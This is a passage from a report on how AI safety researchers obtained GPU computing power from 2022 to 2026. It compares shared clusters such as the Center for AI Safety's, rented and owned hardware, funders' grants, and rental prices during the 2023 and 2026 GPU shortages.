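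Hofvarpnir also worked with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It looked for people who had already published safety research and asked its existing users for advice on whom to admit. This was a sensible way for two infrastructure engineers to judge research, but it favoured established researchers.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened its compute cluster in February 2023 and rents all of the cluster's GPUs from Oracle. According to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, the cluster consists of 32 servers in Oracle's cloud, each with eight A100s, for a total of 256 GPUs. The servers are "bare metal" machines, which means that CAIS doesn't share them with Oracle's other customers. The network between them is fast enough for jobs that run across several servers. Research groups share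 the GPUs and use them for free.

By April 2023, Oracle was one of four large cloud providers limiting customers' access to GPU servers. CAIS, a nonprofit, had 32 full nodes there in February. This is a clear exception to the claim that the shortage shut such groups out, although CAIS may have agreed to the contract before the rush began.

CAIS's descriptions of the cluster don't give its price. Google's 2023 quote for reserved A100s worked out to about $2 an hour each, or about $4.5 million a year for 256 GPUs. At the nearly $4 an hour that Oracle quoted to Pascal's anonymous buyer, they would cost almost $9 million a year. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at just under $200,000, so buying 32 servers would have cost roughly $6.4 million before electricity, a building and staff. At either rental price, CAIS would have spent that much within a year and a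 half. It may well have paid less, since cloud companies often give discounts to large customers.

WEKA, which supplies the storage software for the CAIS cluster, published a case study titled *Center for AI Safety*. In it, Steven Basart, who led research and development at CAIS, said that safety research had recently become very expensive and that it was better for many researchers to share the cost of one cluster than for each to spend millions. WEKA adds that few researchers have the skills to build a cluster and that campuses lack space and power for new ones. WEKA used the phrase "GPU scarcity" in a heading, but none of Basart's remarks is about cloud companies running out of GPUs.

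A rented cluster still takes a lot of work to run. CAIS at first used Oracle's storage service, which became a bottleneck as the cluster grew, and one user unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of data. CAIS was already paying for drives inside the GPU servers, but 70 percent of their space was unused. Switching to those drives cut its cloud storage bill by 90 percent, according to WEKA, which was advertising the software CAIS used to do this. A graduate student who rents a couple of GPUs avoids these problems but has no engineers to help when something breaks.

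#### What came out of it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that by November 2023 about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers. If all of them had been active at once, there would have been four GPUs for each project and little more than one for each user. That is about what the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had at their own university, though CAIS's users could borrow far more when others were idle. WEKA describes growth from 30 researchers to over 200, which probably overstates the increase, because 30 is the average number using the cluster at any one time and 200 is close to CAIS's count of everyone who had ever joined.

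The cluster supported some influential papers, including the one that introduced GCG, an automated attack on language models, and *The Reversal Curse*, which found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. It's hard to say how much the cluster contributed to each paper. CAIS also lists a large assessment of how trustworthy GPT models are, but the researchers must have tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, so the cluster can have had only a supporting role. Other papers on the list are about detecting Android malware and finding security holes in ordinary software, which many people wouldn't call AI safety.

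CAIS's own staff evidently also used a good part of the cluster. CAIS presented four papers from the list, including the GCG work and the GPT assessment, as highlights of its own research in 2023. Its figures don't separate staff projects from everyone else's.

#### Who could use it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) approved each project in advance. Its *New Project Approval Form* allows a lead researcher to bring up to four collaborators at first and request one or two four-month periods, with reviews in roughly February, June and October. Work that mainly makes AI more capable doesn't qualify. Most users have no limit on their total GPU-hours, but each job must finish within 48 hours unless CAIS staff agree to a longer one. That is long enough to train the smallest Pythia model, but the largest would have needed special permission because it would have taken nearly 12 days on the equivalent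 of the whole cluster.

The cluster's scheduler prioritizes jobs by their size, how long the user has been waiting and how much the user's group has already run compared with other groups. Groups that ask for more GPUs than they need move down the queue faster. This is a looser version of the fixed shares that Gajewski and Conrad proposed for their startup cluster, with the advantage that nobody has to decide the shares beforehand.

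Getting access to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster was harder than getting computing time once admitted. In *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, CAIS told applicants that anyone could apply but that, with limited capacity, the cluster was "primarily for professors". At some point CAIS stopped taking applications. By September 2025 it was accepting new outside users again, but only those with AI safety grants from the philanthropic research funder Schmidt Sciences. People on training programmes and others early in their careers typically got access to only some of the machines.

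These rules favoured professors, most of whom can fall back on a university cluster. All 16 experts whom CAIS lists as example users are professors. But the cluster also supported some work from outside universities, including Gade and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2. CAIS had a practical reason to favour professors, since admitting one also reaches that professor's students.

The cluster seems to have stayed the same size for nearly three years, since CAIS's documentation still listed 256 GPUs in December 2025. WEKA mentions an "initial 10-node cluster", which would have had 80 GPUs, but this appears to describe early use of its storage software and isn't evidence that the cluster later shrank. In autumn 2026, CAIS's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still featured the cluster but didn't give its size.

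### Voltage Park

Voltage Park was almost a hundred times larger. In October 2023 the company said it had 24,000 H100s, bought for roughly $500 million (Cherney and Tong, *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips*). The company belongs to Jed McCaleb's nonprofit, the Navigation Fund, which receives any profits. McCaleb did not run the company or sit on its board or the fund's.

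Voltage Park's $500 million works out to about $21,000 per H100, well below the retail price of around $33,000. The company may have received a bulk discount, or the figure may cover only the chips and not the servers and network around them.

Voltage Park's chief executive, Eric Park, complained that AI teams had to wait months or pay "exorbitant sums" for new hardware. His company aimed to serve customers ranging from large enterprises to research universities and nonprofits, according to Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI*. Voltage Park offered short leases similar to SF Compute's, but on a far larger scale.

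Voltage Park expected to have all its GPUs running by about February 2024, too late for a safety group that was struggling to rent GPUs in the summer of 2023. By then, waits for H100s had already fallen by more than half. Startups were also ahead of nonprofits in Voltage Park's queue.

It is unclear whether any safety group has rented from Voltage Park since. ToolDirectory.AI's *Voltage Park* (2026), a software directory entry, names the coding company Cursor, the search company Phind and researchers at the California Institute of Technology as customers. None of these is a safety group, but companies usually advertise their most famous customers, so a team that rented one server for a weekend wouldn't be listed. The directory lists a starting price of $1.99 an hour for an H100 with no long-term contract. If that is the price per GPU, six hours on an eight-GPU server would cost about $96,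 compared with $590 at AWS's list price in 2023.

The same directory reports that Voltage Park has about 36,000 GPUs and gives 21 January 2026 as the date of its merger with Lightning AI. The directory is a secondary source that benefits from sending readers to the products it lists. Nothing in Voltage Park's history suggests it ever set GPUs aside for safety research. Through its purchase, the nonprofit Navigation Fund came to own one of the world's largest collections of H100s, which safety groups could use on the same terms as any other paying customer.

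### FAR.AI and the second Berkeley grant

FAR.AI had set up a cluster for its staff and partner organisations by December 2023. Its later job advertisement for an *Infrastructure Engineer* describes a cluster built on "bare-metal H100 cloud instances", so FAR.AI was renting too, at least by then. The advertisement is undated but probably from around 2025, because it mentions plans to double the research team, as does a January 2026 announcement.

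The job included tracking the cloud GPU market and helping managers compare sellers. That work is only useful to an organisation that can change supplier fairly often, which suggests that FAR.AI had several sellers to choose from and wasn't locked into a very long contract. Two years earlier, founders had been begging for GPUs. The new engineer would be FAR.AI's first employee hired specifically to run infrastructure, on a salary of $100,000 to $175,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the top of that range would rent about ten H100s for a year.

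In May 2025, three years after the Hofvarpnir grant, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,587,634 for Steinhardt's lab, again over three years. This time the money went to UC Berkeley, to support Steinhardt, his graduate students and others affiliated with the university. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2025) lists the purpose as "purchasing compute".

The grant could have been for buying servers or renting them, and its size doesn't show which. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would rent about 49 H100s continuously for three years. At the prices Pascal gave in 2023 for eight-H100 servers, $300,000 to $380,000, it would buy six to eight servers, or 48 to 64 GPUs, but running costs would be extra. The three-year term doesn't show which either, because the Hofvarpnir grant also lasted three years and that organisation owned machines.

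Open Philanthropy described the 2022 grant as money "to create and maintain a compute cluster", which plainly involves hardware. The 2025 entry mentions no cluster, and people in AI commonly use "compute" for GPU time, however they get it. The wording is only a slight hint, but rented time is at least as likely as purchased hardware, so the 2025 grant is not a reliable example of a funder buying GPUs.

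### Universities, a science funder and venture investors

Some universities have their own clusters. The University at Albany has 24 of Nvidia's eight-A100 servers on its premises, according to UAlbany's *AI Supercomputer Access Request*. That's 192 GPUs, three-quarters as many as CAIS rents for researchers around the world. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) got a smaller cluster, with 40 H100s, in autumn 2024. According to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*, the department hosts and manages the cluster, and researchers apply through a faculty member affiliated with HAI.

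Neither university reserves its cluster for safety research. A safety researcher at Albany can apply to use the university's cluster like any colleague, but one at an independent nonprofit can't.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) offers a closer model of what a funder could do with its own hardware. It built a cluster of 1,024 H100s for life-science research, which has four times as many GPUs as CAIS's cluster, and of a newer type. CZI invites outside scientists to apply for time on it. In early 2025 it collected applications monthly, for projects lasting up to a year. No safety funder is known to have built anything comparable.

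The investors who pooled GPUs in 2023 did so for companies they had funded. Index Ventures used Oracle's GPUs, so it was sharing rented machines, as CAIS did. It isn't clear whether Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross owned their cluster. In a Hacker News discussion of a cluster of about 2,000 H100s, apparently theirs, several users guessed that the two men had leased it from a cloud company. Another thought they must own it because the announcement listed the GPUs' total weight in kilograms, though that may have been a joke.

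Investors were well placed to rent GPUs for startups. A seller that doubts whether a new startup will still exist in three years may be happy to sign a three-year contract with the startup's investor. Latent Space titled the part of its interview with Conrad about investors' clusters "Credit Risk Arbitrage", presumably referring to this difference in credit risk. A large foundation is at least as safe a customer as a venture capital firm, and it could rent GPUs for its grantees in the same way. CAIS did something similar for its users, few of whom could have signed a contract for 32 nodes.

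The table lists these arrangements in order of date, except for Albany's, which is undated. A dash marks details that these records don't give.

| Arrangement | Date | Money | Hardware | Owner | Who could use it | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofvarpnir Studios | Grant in March 2022 | $1,443,540 over three years | Mixed GPUs, number unknown | Hofvarpnir and participating labs | Steinhardt's lab, CHAI and other chosen safety researchers | – |
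| Center for AI Safety | Opened February 2023 | – | 256 A100s | Oracle | Approved safety projects, mainly professors' | 32 papers by November 2023 |
| Friedman and Gross | 2023 | – | Over 2,500 H100s | Unclear | Startups they had invested in | – |
| Index Ventures | August 2023 | – | A100s and H100s | Oracle | Its youngest startups | – |
| Voltage Park | Announced October 2023 | About $500 million | 24,000 H100s at first | Voltage Park, owned by the Navigation Fund | Paying customers | – |
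| FAR.AI | Running by December 2023 | – | H100s by about 2025, number unknown | A cloud company, by about 2025 | Staff and partners | – |
| Stanford HAI | Autumn 2024 | – | 40 H100s | Apparently Stanford | Researchers affiliated with HAI | – |
| CZI | Applications in early 2025 | – | 1,024 H100s | CZI | Life scientists, by application | – |
| Steinhardt's lab | Grant in May 2025 | $2,587,634 over three years | – | Unclear | The lab and others at Berkeley | – |
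| University at Albany | – | – | 192 A100s | Apparently the university | Its own researchers | – |

### Pooling and owning

Hofvarpnir, the oldest safety cluster in the table, is the only one whose operators clearly bought hardware. CAIS and FAR.AI both rented. Pooling and ownership are separate choices, though discussions of what funders should pay for often mention them together. CAIS pooled a cluster it didn't own, and Albany's servers belong to one institution.

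For most researchers, it matters little who buys or rents the servers. CAIS and Hofvarpnir users got free time on machines that someone else maintained, if the people in charge agreed that their projects were safety research. Customers of Voltage Park, the Navigation Fund's company, got what they paid for. The 24,000 H100s that Voltage Park bought are therefore much weaker evidence of safety groups' access than the 256 A100s that CAIS rented.

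Ownership matters more to the organisation that runs the cluster. While its contract lasts, CAIS has GPUs that no richer customer can take. When the contract ends, it has to negotiate again under the market conditions at the time, and it has no hardware to sell. Hofvarpnir could keep its machines for as long as they worked, but it had to deal with racks of the wrong width. Its GPUs were also getting older, whereas an organisation that rents can move to newer chips when its contract ends.

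Neither arrangement prevents shortages before conference deadlines. Pooling works well when people need GPUs at different times, but if all five researchers in the example have a paper due on the same day, each is back to one GPU. Machine-learning researchers mostly submit to the same few conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, so they want to run their last experiments in the same weeks. CAIS warns its users that reserving GPUs before those deadlines may be difficult or impossible.

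DasSarma's complaint about missing GPUs before deadlines was about Amazon, although a commercial cloud should cope better than a shared pool because most of its customers aren't preparing NeurIPS papers. If a safety group could choose only one remedy, the best might be a small budget for on-demand rental alongside its place in a pool, provided that the cloud had machines free the week they were needed.

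### Missing reasons and refusals

Grant databases reliably record who received money, how much, and when the funder awarded it. But hardware arrives later than money, so the award date doesn't show when the hardware was ready to use. Voltage Park, for example, had bought its GPUs by October 2023 but didn't expect to have them all switched on until February 2024.

The databases also omit any computing power that a group buys out of a general grant. FAR.AI announced in January 2026 that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during the previous year from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans for more researchers, a governance team, fellowships and workshops. It doesn't mention computing power, although FAR.AI was running an H100 cluster and research on that scale requires one. Someone who searched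 funders' records for the word "compute" would find Steinhardt's $2.6 million but miss FAR.AI's spending. A rise in grants labelled as compute could therefore reflect only a change in how funders label grants.

The records also don't show how many groups asked for GPUs in 2023 and were refused. CAIS reported that it had taken on 63 projects but not how many had applied, and Good Ventures lists only the grants it made. The closest thing to evidence of unmet demand is CAIS's notice that it had limited capacity and preferred professors, which implies that it had more applicants than it could serve.

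Funders seldom publish their reasons for choosing one arrangement over another, so judging whether the shortage influenced them takes other evidence. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on new technologies, is an exception. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, a call for proposals with a deadline of 31 October 2026, invites people to build computing clusters that individuals and communities can own. Foresight states that most projects in the field rent their computing power. It objects to this because renting can expose sensitive data, prices are rising, and cloud companies or a government might one day use the GPUs for something else.

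These arguments are about security and the risk of losing access in the future. Foresight doesn't mention 2023. Its grants are also small, typically $30,000 to $100,000, and the top of that range is a third of the lowest price Pascal gave for a single eight-H100 server.

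## Comparing years: did the shortage move funders toward owned or pooled hardware?

The dates don't fit well with the idea that the shortage turned funders toward hardware. If it had, they should mostly have paid for cloud rental before the shortage, switched to clusters during it, and gradually returned to renting once GPUs were easy to rent again. But Hofvarpnir Studios was already buying machines for safety researchers in early 2022, and people in the field were already arguing about whether to rent or own.

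### The argument before the shortage

*Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you* appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, apparently in February 2022. It called for an organisation independent of any university to run the shared cluster.

The post identifies two main obstacles. University bureaucracy made it hard to hire engineers, pay them well and buy equipment, and groups that each managed a few servers missed out on economies of scale. Researchers also lost time applying for computing grants and setting up their software again whenever they changed systems, and some independent researchers had no GPU with enough memory. These problems would have existed even if cloud GPUs had been plentiful.

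The post also raises doubts, noting that some groups could already use large university clusters, that decisions about access might become political, and that the author knew of nobody willing to run the organisation. Nobody seems to have published the poll's results, so the post shows why one person thought a cluster would help but not how many researchers agreed.

A commenter, apparently the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, replied that funders should give researchers money to spend on Google Cloud instead of building a cluster. Google's TPU Research Cloud programme already lent researchers the company's AI chips (TPUs) for free. According to the commenter, many sat unused because the programme didn't cover the ordinary cloud charges that came with them, and people who couldn't pay the $500 a month for those charges were giving up more than $50,000 a month of TPU time.

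A funder could therefore get a hundred dollars' worth of computing for each dollar it spent, at least for researchers whose software ran on TPUs. The commenter suggested paying everyone's bills from one account, as an earlier group called Tensorfork had done.

The author was mostly persuaded and said that a shared cluster would be much less urgent if this worked. But Google's programme was essentially charity and might end at any time, so a cluster still looked safer in the long run. The commenter's answer rested on three premises:

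- Running a cluster is not something safety researchers are good at, compared with the large cloud companies.
- Hardware gets steadily more out of date, so money put into a backup cluster loses value while the free chips last.
- If the free chips disappear, researchers can change plans for a while or pay normal prices like everyone else.

### How the premises held up in 2023

The shortage weakened the third premise most, because "normal prices" assumes that a machine is available and that the seller will rent it for a short time. In 2023, a researcher who lost free access and needed several linked nodes of H100s might have found a waitlist, a one-year minimum contract, or a price well above budget. The premise was a little optimistic even in 2022, since Nova DasSarma had found Amazon's A100 servers sold out before conference deadlines.

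The case for making better use of existing chips was much stronger for smaller jobs. *How Real is the GPU Shortage?*, an article in The Information that seems to date from late 2023, described startups so desperate that they built bots to search cloud companies' websites for available servers. It also quoted Gennady Pekhimenko, whose company CentML helped customers use chips more efficiently, as saying that the real problem was inefficient use of the chips people already had. He had a commercial interest in that view, but other founders also recommended running smaller open models on old V100s, which would have been enough for many safety experiments.

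The commenter was also right that losing access was not a catastrophe. A doctoral student who can't get GPUs for three months may miss a conference, but someone who has signed a long contract can go bankrupt, as Evan Conrad of San Francisco Compute nearly did.

The first premise remained largely true. Hofvarpnir's founders knew a lot about computers but still lost time to racks that fit badly. CAIS avoided that problem by renting its servers, though a rented pool also needs engineers. The premise is a stronger argument against each lab running its own machines than against a shared cluster, which can hire someone who is good at running them. The original argument about economies of scale made the same point.

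The second premise looked correct for about two years. Cheah says the H100 arrived in March 2023 and was three times as powerful as the A100 at twice the price. By that measure, a dollar spent on A100s just before then bought two-thirds as much computing as a dollar spent on H100s. But the market value of an old GPU depends on demand as well as speed, and rents for old GPUs rose in 2026.

The 2023 shortage was a reasonable argument for securing some guaranteed capacity, but not much of a reason to own the hardware, since a long rental contract also guarantees capacity.

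### What funders did in each period

The table sets funders' known choices beside the state of the rental market.

| Period | Renting the best GPUs | Known choices by safety funders and clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2022 | Possible, but difficult before deadlines | Open Philanthropy paid for Hofvarpnir's expansion |
| December 2022 to early 2024 | Waitlists, long contracts and high prices | CAIS opened its rented cluster, FAR.AI set up a cluster, and donors on Manifund paid for computing and API credits |
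| Early 2024 to late 2025 | Much easier and cheaper | CAIS kept its cluster, FAR.AI rented H100s, and Open Philanthropy paid for more computing at Berkeley |
| 2026 | Scarce again | Foresight offered small grants for clusters that communities own |

The only clear case of a funder paying for purchased hardware predates the shortage. CAIS's cluster opened less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so CAIS had probably decided on it earlier. FAR.AI's cluster is the most likely to have been a response to the shortage, but FAR.AI gave no reason for building it and was renting its GPUs by about 2025.

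There is no visible move toward owned hardware that the shortage could have caused. There is some pooling, but it started before the shortage. A handful of cases is too few to be conclusive, and funders may have changed their minds without announcing it.

No safety funder seems to have given the 2023 shortage as its reason for paying for a cluster. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Index Ventures did react to the shortage, assembling pools of GPUs for startups they had backed. Wallstreetcn's *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service, describes these pools as a direct response to cloud providers favouring bigger customers. Investors had a reason to advertise the pools, since a supply of GPUs attracts founders. Foundations have less reason to explain their decisions, so their silence is only weak evidence that the shortage didn't influence them.

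The closest thing to the missing statement is *Just Compute*, an undated Effective Altruism Forum proposal for a charity that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and share them among academics and nonprofits. Its main stated benefits are supporting socially useful research, being easy to pitch to donors, and slowing the leading AI companies by using up chips they would otherwise get. The worry about access came up only when a commenter asked why researchers wouldn't prefer cash, which they could spend on any cloud or on something else.

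The proposer replied that owning a data centre had seemed attractive partly because of "concerns about robustness of the availability of compute", but admitted that it would probably be far too much overhead. In both threads, someone proposed a shared cluster, a commenter asked why not just give researchers money for the cloud, and the proposer largely conceded. Another commenter on *Just Compute* gave a different reason to buy, arguing that if GPU time is going to become much more valuable, owning chips locks in today's price, while a grant of cloud credit buys less and less.

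### Other reasons to pool

Open models were getting larger. A single gaming card had been useful to Hofvarpnir's first users, but Llama 2 70B doesn't fit even on an A100 at normal precision. A funder who wanted academics to work on a model that size had to get them several GPUs in one node, regardless of the rental market. This explains why shared clusters had fast connections between GPUs, but not why anyone would buy the hardware rather than rent it.

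Pooling also spreads the cost of staff. A cluster needs roughly the same engineering staff whether it serves one lab or 20. FAR.AI advertised such a job at up to $175,000 a year. That is a large share of a small lab's budget, but less than $3,000 per project if spread over the 63 projects that CAIS supported.

Changes in funding are the hardest explanation to separate from the shortage because of their timing. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders' philanthropic fund had become a major source of money for AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any comparison of safety funding before and after that month therefore reflects both events. By 2023, people in the field were complaining that good projects outnumbered the available grants.

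Having less money could have made funders favor pooled hardware, since a pool wastes fewer GPU-hours, but it could also have made them less likely to spend millions on servers up front. The shortage may therefore have made some funders want hardware that they could no longer afford after FTX's collapse. Nothing in the grant records supports this explanation, but the records would look the same if it were true.

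If a cluster exists because GPUs were scarce, it should no longer be needed once they are easy to rent, but if it exists because models are large and engineers are expensive, it should keep operating.

### The easing of 2024

By February 2024, Nvidia's delivery times had fallen sharply, companies were reselling spare H100s and AWS was offering short reservations. Tom's Hardware reported that companies training their own language models still faced delays of several months for large clusters, while other customers had become choosier about price and wanted smaller clusters.

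The shortage eased mostly at the cluster sizes that safety groups use. Cheah explained in October 2024 that many startups had switched from training models from scratch to fine-tuning open ones, which usually takes a single node. Some had multi-year reservations on large clusters they no longer needed, so they resold the time through companies such as Runpod, Vast.ai and San Francisco Compute. He estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world wanted 16 or more nodes of H100s, and that there were more than 50 clusters of that size. With short rentals at $1 to $2 an hour, he advised renting rather than buying.

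Researchers did rent GPUs from these companies, for example for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions*. A funder that had turned to hardware only because cloud providers had no spare capacity could have gone back to funding rentals.

However, CAIS kept its cluster at the same size for nearly two years after the shortage began to ease. This suggests that people valued the cluster because it was free and maintained for them, as CAIS had always claimed. Inertia could also explain it, since CAIS may have been partway through a long contract with Oracle, and an organisation with a working cluster and hundreds of users doesn't shut it down because prices have dropped.

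Open Philanthropy's second grant to Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley is harder to explain by scarcity, because it came in May 2025, when H100s were cheap and easy to find. Memory of the 2023 shortage may have influenced the funder, but a growing lab that worked on bigger models would have needed the money anyway.

So the easing produced no clear return to the cloud, partly because CAIS, at least, had never left it.

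### The shortage of 2026

Rents for H100s rose again from late 2025. Latent.Space, the newsletter that had published Cheah's account of the fall, reported in *H100 prices are melting UP* that the fall "did not last". SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, put the price of a one-year contract at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026 in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The firm attributed the rise to heavy use of AI coding tools, image and video generation, and well-funded AI companies taking whatever GPUs they could find. Memory chips had also become much more expensive, which raised server prices and led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new clusters.

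SemiAnalysis described on-demand GPUs of every type as sold out. When it looked for eight nodes of H100s or the slightly newer H200s, half of the providers it asked had none available. Some of the larger GPU clouds had stopped selling single nodes, which matters more to a small safety group than any price change. SemiAnalysis sells market data and helps AI companies find GPUs, so it benefits when buyers feel urgency, but other evidence supports its account.

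On 24 April, The Information (2026) reported that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting GPUs to their own teams and larger customers. Its sources were founders, investors and a person with direct knowledge. Microsoft and Nvidia didn't immediately respond to MT Newswires' request for comment (*Microsoft Tightens Grip on Nvidia GPUs, Pressuring AI Startups*, 2026).

According to Wallstreetcn, Microsoft required customers who wanted Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to rent at least 1,000 for at least a year. The image-generation startup Krea was paying $3.70 an hour per Blackwell under a different contract that spring. At that rate, Microsoft's minimum would cost about $32 million, and Open Philanthropy's entire 2025 grant to Berkeley would cover less than a month.

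Few safety groups would have wanted 1,000 Blackwells, so two of Microsoft's other restrictions probably affected them more. Customers waited weeks or months even for older Nvidia chips, and Microsoft could withdraw access from pay-as-you-go customers who left their servers idle for a few hours. Researchers often leave servers idle while they spend a day working out what an experiment showed.

Microsoft also sorted its customers into tiers. About 1,000 of the biggest spenders came first, and small businesses at the bottom dealt with a distributor instead of Microsoft. A university might rank fairly high if Microsoft counted everything the whole campus spent, an advantage that an independent nonprofit didn't have.

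Other sellers were demanding longer contracts. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist's blog post relaying news reports, says CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three. At a panel hosted by The Information, Roman Chernin of the GPU cloud Nebius recalled that startups had signed "crazy three- and four-year deals" during the previous shortage without knowing if they would survive that long.

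The largest AI companies were also reserving future capacity. In April Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of computing, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Researchers inside big companies had to compete for GPUs too. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, said that when he asked for more, he could be told that Nvidia had already sold them (Goldman 2026, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*).

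#### How far prices rose

Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, reports that H100 rents rose 35 percent between January and October 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives 54 percent for the same period. Both figures trace back to an Andreessen Horowitz blog post that used numbers from the firm Ornn Data.

The 35 percent figure is probably the right one. Asianet Newsable explains that Andreessen Horowitz also compared rents with what they would have been if each GPU had lost value steadily over six years, and found them 9 to 143 percent higher. iXBT gives the same range for the year's rent increases, from 9 percent for the A100 to 143 percent for the H200, so it seems to have mistaken the six-year comparison for the change over the year.

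Other firms' prices are reasonably consistent with a 35 percent rise. Silicon Data put the rental price of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 as the average for completed rentals at GPU clouds on 16 October. The rise from $2 to $2.74 is 37 percent, although the two prices come from different indexes.

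A small group would usually pay more than that. EconoTimes also reports a median advertised price of $3.53 for on-demand H100s in mid-October, from a sample of 34 providers. Nebius raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

These prices are still well below the $8 that Cheah remembers from 2023. Six hours on an eight-GPU server would cost about $169 at the median advertised price, less than a third of what it would have cost at AWS's list price three years earlier. For a group with modest needs, the main difficulty in the 2026 shortage is finding an available machine that a seller will rent for an afternoon.

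### Owners, pools and renters in 2026

Safety groups have published almost nothing about how they fared in 2026, so this comparison relies on companies. CloudPe, an Indian cloud provider, told The New Indian Express that it was partly protected because it had bought many of its GPUs before prices rose. It still expected GPU cloud prices in India to rise 15 to 20 percent over the following 12 to 18 months. CloudPe benefits if customers think its costs are low, but its reasoning is sound.

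Buying hardware only works for those who buy early, because a funder that buys in response to a shortage pays shortage prices. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU that a small lab might consider, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026.

Some founders were considering buying GPUs anyway. Collin McLelland, who runs Collide, a startup that makes AI software for the oil and gas industry, was thinking of spending about $500,000 on GPUs and housing them in someone else's data centre. "Most people are just afraid of hardware," he said, according to Wallstreetcn, adding that he had owned oil wells. He believed buying would be cheaper over several years, and he thought his company's greatest risk was not having computing power when he needed it.

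Whether he is right depends on how heavily the GPUs are used. Suppose a group wanted one H100 continuously for three years from October 2023 and signed a new one-year contract each October at roughly the market rate of $4 an hour, then $2, then $1.70. It would have paid about $67,000. At the 2023 server prices in Clay Pascal's survey, with his allowance for power and hosting, buying would have cost $42,000 to $56,000 per GPU, and the group would still own the H100 at the end.

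That favours buying, but more than half of the rent is for the first year, at shortage prices. The calculation also leaves out staff costs and assumes the GPU is always in use. A group that used its GPU less than about 60 percent of the time would have spent less by renting by the hour at those rates, if it could have found one to rent. DasSarma guessed that labs used their own machines about half the time.

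Sharing can raise that figure, and many companies evidently leave much of their GPU capacity idle. Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, cites a finding by the software company Cast AI that 95 percent of the GPU capacity at thousands of organisations was idle, partly because they had taken more than they needed for fear of losing access later. Cast AI sells tools for cutting this kind of waste, so its estimate may be too high. IT Brew reported a similar complaint from April 2023, when the head of a GPU startup told The Information that large clouds rented out servers around the clock and that customers left many of them idle for some of that time.

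Long rental contracts also protected customers for a while. Those who had signed at a fixed price in 2024 or 2025 were paying less than the going rate by August 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. But many startups' two- or three-year contracts were running out, and cloud companies were raising prices or giving the GPUs to other customers. CAIS could face the same problem with Oracle, a risk Hofvarpnir had avoided by owning its machines. By October even an A100 cost more to rent than it had in January.

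Nonprofit ownership did not obviously protect outsiders. Lightning AI, the company that merged with Voltage Park, had about 40,000 GPUs running that spring, and around 40 customers had requested ten times as many, an average of 10,000 each. Small groups might have been able to rent informally from other customers, since SemiAnalysis had heard of some dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts.

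Investors responded much as they had in 2023. Hemant Taneja of the venture capital firm General Catalyst surveyed founders about their access to computing power, and the firm was considering either a shared pool or negotiating with cloud companies for its startups. No safety funder is known to have done the same. The Foresight Institute came closest to citing the market, with a call for community-owned clusters that lists rising prices among its reasons.

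The clearest academic example comes from India, though it is not specific to safety research. Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand* reports that a shortage of affordable computing power is pushing universities to share GPUs or build their own facilities. RV University in Bengaluru is looking into sharing machines with its neighbours, including late at night when its campus is closed. Cochin University of Science and Technology has opened its cluster of 24 A100s to outside researchers for a fee, and the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur is planning a 2-billion-rupee computing centre.

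The Indian government already subsidises GPU rental, but universities told Mint that they wanted access they could count on for long projects. RV University's vice-chancellor, Ram Kumar Kakani, suggested that every research grant include a fixed number of GPU-hours.
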